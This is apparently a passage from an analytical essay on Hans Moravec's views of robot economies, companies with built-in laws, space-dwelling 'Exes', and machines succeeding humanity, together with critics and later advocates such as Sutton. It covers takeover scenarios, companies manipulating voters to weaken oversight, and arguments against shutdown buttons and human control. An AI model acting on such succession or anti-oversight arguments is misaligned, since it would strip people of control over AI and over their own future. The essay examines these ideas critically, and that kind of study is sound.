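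Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that neither a tax on capital income nor a universal basic income changes this incentive, and that only a tax on each automated task corrects it. Moravec's taxes and pensions would therefore not slow automation, but he did not want to slow it. In the model, the lost sales fall to zero if displaced workers recover all their lost income, which is roughly what Moravec's pension was meant to achieve. The trap is most serious before such a pension exists.

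Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) studies the final stage, when AI can do any job given enough computing power and that power keeps growing. Hiring a person still saves some computing power for use elsewhere, so people continue to earn wages. Average wages are higher than before human-level AI, but they eventually stop rising while the economy keeps growing along with computing power. Restrepo uses estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that might eventually exist. Ten billion brains would perform 10²⁸ operations per second, so labour would receive at most about one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

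This is more hopeful about wages than Moravec's account, but the model assumes that everything produced finds a buyer, which rules out his warehouses full of unsold goods. Almost all income in the model also goes to the owners of computers, so ownership and taxation matter as much as Moravec thought. Even people with rising incomes could struggle if AI systems outbid them for land and energy, a danger that Kulveit and colleagues emphasise.

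Evidence from 2026 does not yet show the collapse in employment that Moravec predicted, although some companies have begun to replace workers with AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. They also report more than 100,000 layoffs of technology workers in 2025, with AI cited as a main cause in more than half the cases. But companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and layoffs in one industry are weak evidence about total employment. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether AI's effect on jobs is visible across the economy. A fall in labour's share of income would fit Moravec's forecast but would not show that AI was the cause, because the share was already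 falling before current AI existed. The same paper cites earlier research that attributed much of the rise in capital's share to housing and price markups. Workers' pay can also rise while their share of income falls, since 40 per cent of $150 is more than half of $100. Autor and Kausik estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) that labour's falling share accounted for 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

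### Would people enjoy it?

Moravec thought that people would adapt well to permanent retirement. He argued that hunter-gatherers in a good climate could collect several days' food in an afternoon, so humans evolved to cope with plenty of leisure. His main modern examples were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where he said foreign workers paid with oil money played the role of total automation. Within a generation, these countries had given their citizens free health care, free education and undemanding government jobs. He also pointed to Switzerland, where prosperity and generous welfare had helped people of different languages and religions live together peacefully.

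Both examples describe the lives of citizens. Moravec mentioned the foreigners who do much of the unpleasant work, including Italian immigrants in Switzerland, but did not ask how content they were. Like his robots, these workers cannot vote, but a society that includes them is much less equal than one in which machines do the work. The examples also provide little evidence about life without jobs, because most Swiss citizens work, as he acknowledged, and many Gulf citizens have government posts.

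The Gulf states fit Moravec's political argument even less well. He relied on voters to protect their pensions, but the countries he used as models were monarchies whose citizens had little power to vote their rulers out. Kulveit and colleagues use oil-funded states as a warning, because a government funded by oil needs less from its citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect.

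### Companies with the law built in

In the economy Moravec described, robots would not be able to vote. He expected few people to object to keeping even superior minds in bondage, because engineers could build robots to enjoy their role, much as evolution has produced worker castes among social insects. Human voters would set the companies' taxes, and human customers would provide most of the companies' income.

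Existing law lets a company own property and make contracts, and courts can fine or dissolve it even if it employs nobody. Moravec wanted to control companies through their software, before they did any harm. A company's mind would work like that of his fourth-generation robot. A powerful reasoning system would make plans, and much simpler modules would score the likely results as good or bad. People would write the law into these modules, perhaps including all of corporate law and human rights, with weights to settle conflicts between rules.

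Suppose such a company considers dumping poisonous waste to save money. Its reasoning system predicts that the plan would be profitable but illegal. The scoring modules penalise lawbreaking so heavily that the plan becomes unattractive, however clever it is. Because the company's own scoring favours obeying the law, it has no reason to look for a way to escape punishment.

Moravec thought companies might still find "creative interpretations" of their laws, so people would need time to tune the rules until they worked as intended. He also proposed "police" clauses, which would require law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue, by refusing to deal with it or by force. Anti-trust clauses would limit collusion and make a company that grew too large divide into competitors. Other clauses would limit the powers that companies could sell to people, so that nobody could buy the means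 to cause mayhem.

### Leaving Earth

People have no laws built into their minds, so someone who turned themselves into a powerful robot could be more dangerous than a company. Moravec did not want to ban this outright, because some people would do it secretly and the authorities would eventually have to confront them. But he also thought unrestricted enhancement would let a few people trample the planet, whether or not they meant to.

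Moravec's compromise was to let people on Earth improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their legal standing as a human, including their pension, their vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive enough money to set up a comfortable home in space and complete freedom there. Voters might let a person leave one copy behind, with its mind altered so that it preferred to stay.

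Moravec called these emigrants Exes, short for ex-humans, and used the same word for ex-companies. Companies would move dangerous research into space because large facilities on Earth would attract high taxes. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid to build a huge laboratory from local materials and send designs home. If the parent company failed, the laboratory would carry on without an owner. Its built-in laws would rarely apply to the situations it met, and they would matter less as it redesigned itself without human supervision. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

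Moravec's economy would regularly produce orphaned space divisions, whose parent companies had failed. Basic goods would be too cheap to earn much profit, so companies would survive only by inventing new products faster than their competitors, and some would fail. High taxes would also push their most dangerous work off the planet. Moravec suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence. A simpler precaution would be a law requiring every space division to shut itself down when its parent failed. By his own reasoning, companies should accept this law, since he expected properly designed ones to be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

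### "It is unstable"

On Earth, the scheme depends on people noticing when a company has found a bad interpretation of its laws. But Moravec also expected companies competing for customers to build detailed models of human psychology and manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set taxes and adjust the laws, so a company could make them less inclined to supervise it without breaking any rule, unless the rules already define and forbid this kind of influence.

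Platt raised a related objection in 1995, asking whether robot companies would exploit loopholes as existing businesses do. Moravec pointed to the police and anti-trust clauses. Platt replied that these were a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and that writing the laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

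The police clauses could still be useful if companies go wrong independently. Suppose there are 100 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of turning rogue. The chance that at least one does is 63 per cent, but the others would almost certainly outnumber the rogues heavily. But if all 100 share the same faulty law, there may be a 1 per cent chance that they all go wrong together, leaving no company to police the rest. Moravec wanted many competing companies, but he also wanted the same basic laws in all of them, which makes a shared fault more likely. Splitting up large companies would not help if each part inherited the fault.

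Kulveit and colleagues identify a problem that would remain even if every company obeyed. They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines fill those roles, votes and consumer choices have much less influence. Each AI system could follow its instructions while society drifted away from what people want. Moravec's manipulative companies are a good example, since he described them as "just doing their job".

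Kulveit and colleagues consider remedies such as taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own, and human oversight of important decisions. They expect companies to evade such rules when obeying them is expensive, and countries that adopt them to fall behind those that do not. Moravec's built-in laws have an advantage over ordinary regulation because they are meant to remove a company's wish to evade them. But a government could still choose weaker laws to attract business, and his mobile companies and competing tribes would give it a strong reason to do so.

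*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. Moravec made the same assumption. If robots stopped improving while people still did some of the essential work, companies and governments would still need those people, who could go on strike.

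## Machines as humanity's successors: the shared claim and its critics

In all three essays, machines replace people as the leading form of intelligence, and Moravec thought people should welcome this. He gave his main reason in one paragraph of "The Universal Robot" and added others when Charles Platt interviewed him for Wired in 1995.

### Two inheritances

Moravec argued in 1991 that people have two kinds of heredity, DNA and culture. Culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. It already contains far more information than the genes do, and it changes much faster. It has also long been moving out of human heads. Brains evolved to hold the skills of a Stone Age life, so people coped with later demands by dividing up labour, going to school and writing things down, and lately by building machines that do some of the thinking on their own.

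A fully intelligent robot would complete this process, because culture could then continue without humans. Such machines would learn human skills and take on human goals and values, so Moravec called them "the children of our minds". Human DNA would survive, at least in libraries, but would matter much less.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim about size. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or less than a gigabyte. A library of a million books, at a megabyte per book, holds over a thousand times as much. But size is a poor measure of importance. Genes build an animal that gets hungry, loves its children and fears death, and much of culture is about those things.

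In *No Loyalty to DNA*, his New Yorker review of *Mind Children*, the writer Brad Leithauser (1989) argued that modern readers can follow *Gilgamesh*, or Hamlet's speech about death, because they too are going to die. He thought immortal beings would make extraordinary art of their own, but that much of what people now revere "would suffer in translation". He suggested that people may make themselves extinct on the day they become immortal.

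Moravec gave Platt a more practical argument, that sooner or later the climate, an unstable Sun, an incurable disease or a comet will cause a disaster that humans in their present form cannot survive. This is hard to dispute over a long enough period. If the chance of such a disaster is one in a thousand each century and never falls, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a million.

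The same figures give no reason to hurry. Waiting a century would carry a one-in-a-thousand risk, which is worth taking if people can use the time to reduce the risk of the change by more than that. The argument also doesn't require replacing anyone. In "The Age of Robots", Moravec described intelligent machines controlling the asteroids that threaten Earth while the people on it stayed as they were.

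When Platt said that the machines would bring about humanity's demise, Moravec rejected the word. He called the robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does. He even thought robots were more likely than biological children to bring the dead back. The comparison with children holds if people live out their lives and choose to have no more children, but not if machines push living people aside, because parents normally die of causes unrelated to their children.

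### What happens to everyone else

Calling machines children does not settle how they will treat their parents, and Moravec's answer changed from text to text.

| Text | What happens to ordinary people | What protects them |
|---|---|---|
| "The Universal Robot" (1991) | They live on Earth, a nature preserve that machines subsidise from space, or they upload | The machines' goodwill |
| "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1992) | Uploaded people fail or change until they are no longer human; superminds sometimes re-create people from the past | The superminds' curiosity |
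| "The Age of Robots" (1993) | They retire on pensions, or give up their rights and emigrate | Laws built into companies, police clauses and a ban on Exes living on Earth |
| Platt's interview (1995) | They retire comfortably until machines from space take the planet, and may be re-created afterwards | Built-in laws and police clauses at first, then only the machines' interest in their ancestors |

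Only the 1993 and 1995 versions include any means of enforcement, and it works only while the companies on Earth are stronger than whatever lives beyond it. Yet Moravec wrote in the 1993 essay that the space frontier would develop faster than "Earth's tame economy". If the Exes' resources grew by 20 per cent a year and those of Earth's companies by 10 per cent, the Exes would overtake the companies in 53 years, even if the companies started with a hundred times as much. These growth rates are invented, but any lasting advantage in growth would eventually put the Exes ahead.

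In 1995 Moravec told Platt that machines in space would outstrip those on Earth and eventually want the planet. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". The laws built into Earth's companies would not protect people, because the machines arriving from space would no longer obey them.

Moravec described an expanding bubble of cyberspace in a draft of his next book, excerpted in Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. The bubble absorbs everything it meets, including whole alien biospheres, and travels as fast as any warning could. The inhabitants may carry on as simulations without noticing, "more secure in their existence" because powerful minds value them, but nobody asks for their consent. If Penrose or Searle is right that running a program cannot produce consciousness, the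 bubble kills them, because their simulations would not be conscious.

### Would the successors care about people?

Without the laws, people's safety depends on what the machines value. According to Platt, Moravec reasoned that machines will develop from human programming as a child develops from its parents' DNA, and should therefore keep many human priorities. Moravec also expected them to take an interest in people as their own past, much as people now study how life began. That interest offers little assurance of safety, since biologists who study the origins of life do nothing to protect bacteria. Moravec had also predicted, at the start of his 1991 essay, that robots would slowly develop "purposes of their own".

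His 1993 argument from reputation is better. A person can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, but Moravec thought an Ex could remember billions. Exes would also live indefinitely, so a cheat could never outlive a bad reputation. Honest Exes would therefore find it easier to trade and form partnerships.

This explains why Exes might treat one another well. It helps humans only if Exes judge each other by how they treat beings with little to offer. People rarely apply that standard. A farmer who slaughters cattle, for example, can still have excellent credit. Moravec also expected Exes to eat neighbours that fell behind, and thought being eaten might be "routine" for people who left Earth too late.

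He then described a process that could erode even well-established decency. Each Ex might divide its mind into a detailed design, which it changes often, and a constitution of basic principles, which it almost never questions. Occasionally an accident or long study would alter a constitution slightly, or one Ex would copy part of another's. These constitutions, which he said would be "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world", would spread if they helped their owners and die out if they were harmful.

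Suppose half of all Exes refuse on principle to use inhabited planets for raw material, and that this leaves them a further 1 per cent behind the others each time they rebuild themselves. After a thousand rounds they would hold about one part in 23,000 of the total resources, even if none of them abandoned the principle. Selection could also favour kindness, as it presumably did among humans, but only where kindness helps an Ex compete, and kindness to humans is the kind least likely to do so.

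### Critics from 1989 to 2000

Most of the early critics had read *Mind Children* rather than the essays. One exception, who wrote Ars Electronica's 1991 summary of "The Universal Robot", called the essay a "horror scenario" of a society that works nicely without humans. Moravec had written that society could run increasingly well without people, but he meant this to introduce their retirement on the preserve.

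Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was responding to *Mind Children*, as Penrose had in his review. According to Platt, he complained that the book was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, explained the comparison in an interview with Bernhard Pörksen, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. He was worried about the idea that a human being is just a machine for processing information. The Nazis had described Jews as vermin, which helped to legitimise mass murder, and he thought that describing people as replaceable machines could make their end seem bearable too. He did not think that Moravec was a Nazi or that superior robots were close.

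Moravec's cheerfulness about the takeover supports part of this criticism. The comparison fits the 1993 essay much less well, since people who remain human in it keep the vote, a pension and the Earth. Weizenbaum also told Pörksen that men who talk of building children envy women's ability to bear them. When Platt suggested something similar to Moravec, whom cancer had left infertile, Moravec replied that his obsession with robots began long before his illness. His motives don't affect whether the argument is sound.

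The mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge said that Moravec "puts the rest of the technological optimists to shame", and added that he meant it as praise. Platt quotes the remark without linking it to a particular text.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, presented Moravec's predictions as a warning in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which Wired published in April 2000. He quoted a passage from Moravec's 1998 book *Robot* that compared humans with South America's marsupials, most of which died out after rival mammals arrived from the north. Moravec had written that in a completely free market, robot industries would drive the price of matter, energy and space beyond human reach. He proposed taxes and laws as a remedy, much as he had in 1993, but Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. Joy also rejected the idea of mind children,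 writing that "the robots would in no sense be our children".

### The argument returns

Gwern (2026) wrote the list *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* after a journalist secured an interview with Moravec that April. Gwern says Moravec has been publicly silent for almost two decades, and asks whether he still thinks that robots displacing humans is "the best thing we could hope for". That phrase is from Platt's summary of Moravec's views, not a quotation from Moravec.

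Other writers have continued to discuss Moravec's ideas. Robin Hanson's Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) borrows his phrase "mind children" and argues that people must free their artificial descendants to choose what they become. Laura Spinney's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told AI researchers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about biological reproduction, since people could upload themselves instead. A critic, Ruby Thelot, names Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) as early promoters of the dream that technology will free the mind from the body.

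The most eminent defender of succession today is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a method by which machines learn from reward. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation controls humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level.
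4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that control will inevitably pass to AI or to augmented humans. This last step is the weakest in his argument. In Moravec's 1993 scheme, ordinary voters governed companies far cleverer than themselves, and Sutton did not explain why no such arrangement could last. As he acknowledged, inevitability would not make the outcome good.

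He welcomes succession because he sees it as a great transition in the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to minds that understand and design other minds. Current AI fits this description poorly because developers train neural networks without fully understanding the result. Patel gave this as one reason to worry about handing power to AI.

Sutton did not mention Moravec when he made this case, but their views are similar. Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate the AIs' achievements. David A. Price's Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, quotes Sutton as saying there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". Leithauser had quoted Moravec as saying he had "no loyalty to DNA".

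Moravec and Sutton disagree about whether people may keep such machines under control. Moravec expected few qualms about keeping superior robots in bondage on Earth. Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves and has suggested regarding some of them as citizens, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He asked Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

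According to Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that the purpose of AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. Moravec used the same phrase in the abstracts of his 1991 and 1993 essays, but it is ordinary enough that Faggella may have come up with it independently.

Landymore objects that people who call humanity an expendable stepping stone still give it an important role in the cosmos. This objection is weak, since someone who values minds in general can value humans for producing better ones. Sutton is easier to criticize when he says that human extinction might be acceptable if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. The universe has no preferences, so "best" must mean best by somebody's values.

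Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Price that few people believe humans should get out of the way, but that these few hold positions of great influence. It therefore matters whether anyone else would get a say.

### Consent, values and consciousness

Both Moravec and Sutton say that the change should be voluntary. Moravec told Platt that people would be free to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious and has their interests at heart. But each purchase is a decision about a household machine, and the buyers never agree to the eventual takeover. Asked about people who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec said "they'll get used to it". He also said that progress is "inflicted on people" as evolution is, which is hard to reconcile with a free choice.

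Sutton's best reply is that most people have never had much influence over the future. They do not control nuclear weapons or, in practice, their own governments. He also told Patel that humans should not feel entitled to get their way because they were here first. But people usually see their lack of control over nuclear weapons as a problem, and it is a poor reason to accept less control over everything else.

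An article from Forethought offers a different defense of handing decisions to philosophically reflective AIs, arguing that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. This would be a strong argument if people could confirm that the AIs were better judges, and if beings who may never exist have a claim on decisions made now. Protecting everyone's rights might not prevent succession either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* points out that AI researchers could pursue their own aims, and AIs could then pursue theirs, until humans had lost power without anyone violating humans' property rights.

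Patel asked Sutton to imagine that the next generation of humans would be Nazis. People would not want to hand over power to them just because they were human, so calling AIs family is not enough reason to hand power to AIs. Patel suggested teaching AIs values as good parents do, by encouraging honesty and a refusal to cause harm, but not planning the child's life.

Sutton asked whether any values are universal, and said that children always have some that seem strange to their grandparents. This is the best defence of Moravec's changing constitutions, since few people today would want medieval parents to have fixed their values for ever. But human generations that disagree still share the same kind of body and much the same needs, which Exes would not share with humans. Patel's proposal also requires only values that most parents would accept, not universal ones. In *The future of AI*, the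 abstract of a talk, Sutton prefers decentralised cooperation to central control based on fear. But Moravec expected that in a decentralised world of competing machines, selection would rewrite the moral code.

Even successors with excellent values would be a poor replacement for humanity if they felt nothing, because nobody would be there to enjoy what they built. Moravec answered with his theory that a mind gains an inner life by attributing feelings to itself. He told Blair that a robot could look back on its own behaviour and say "I was loving" or "I was afraid", and that this comes very close to human consciousness.

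Leithauser found the weak step in *Mind Children*. Moravec first puts a robot's "pleasure" and "pain" signals in quotation marks, then drops the marks and writes as though the robot had the feelings. A reader who thinks feelings are nothing more than such signals will accept this step, but anyone else needs an argument for it.

Faggella makes consciousness one of his conditions for a worthy successor. This is more cautious than assuming that machines would be conscious, but there is no agreed test for whether a machine is. Without one, replacing people with machines risks ending all experience on Earth except that of other animals. The nature preserve of 1991 and the protected Earth of 1993 avoid that risk, because people would still be alive if the machines turned out to feel nothing.
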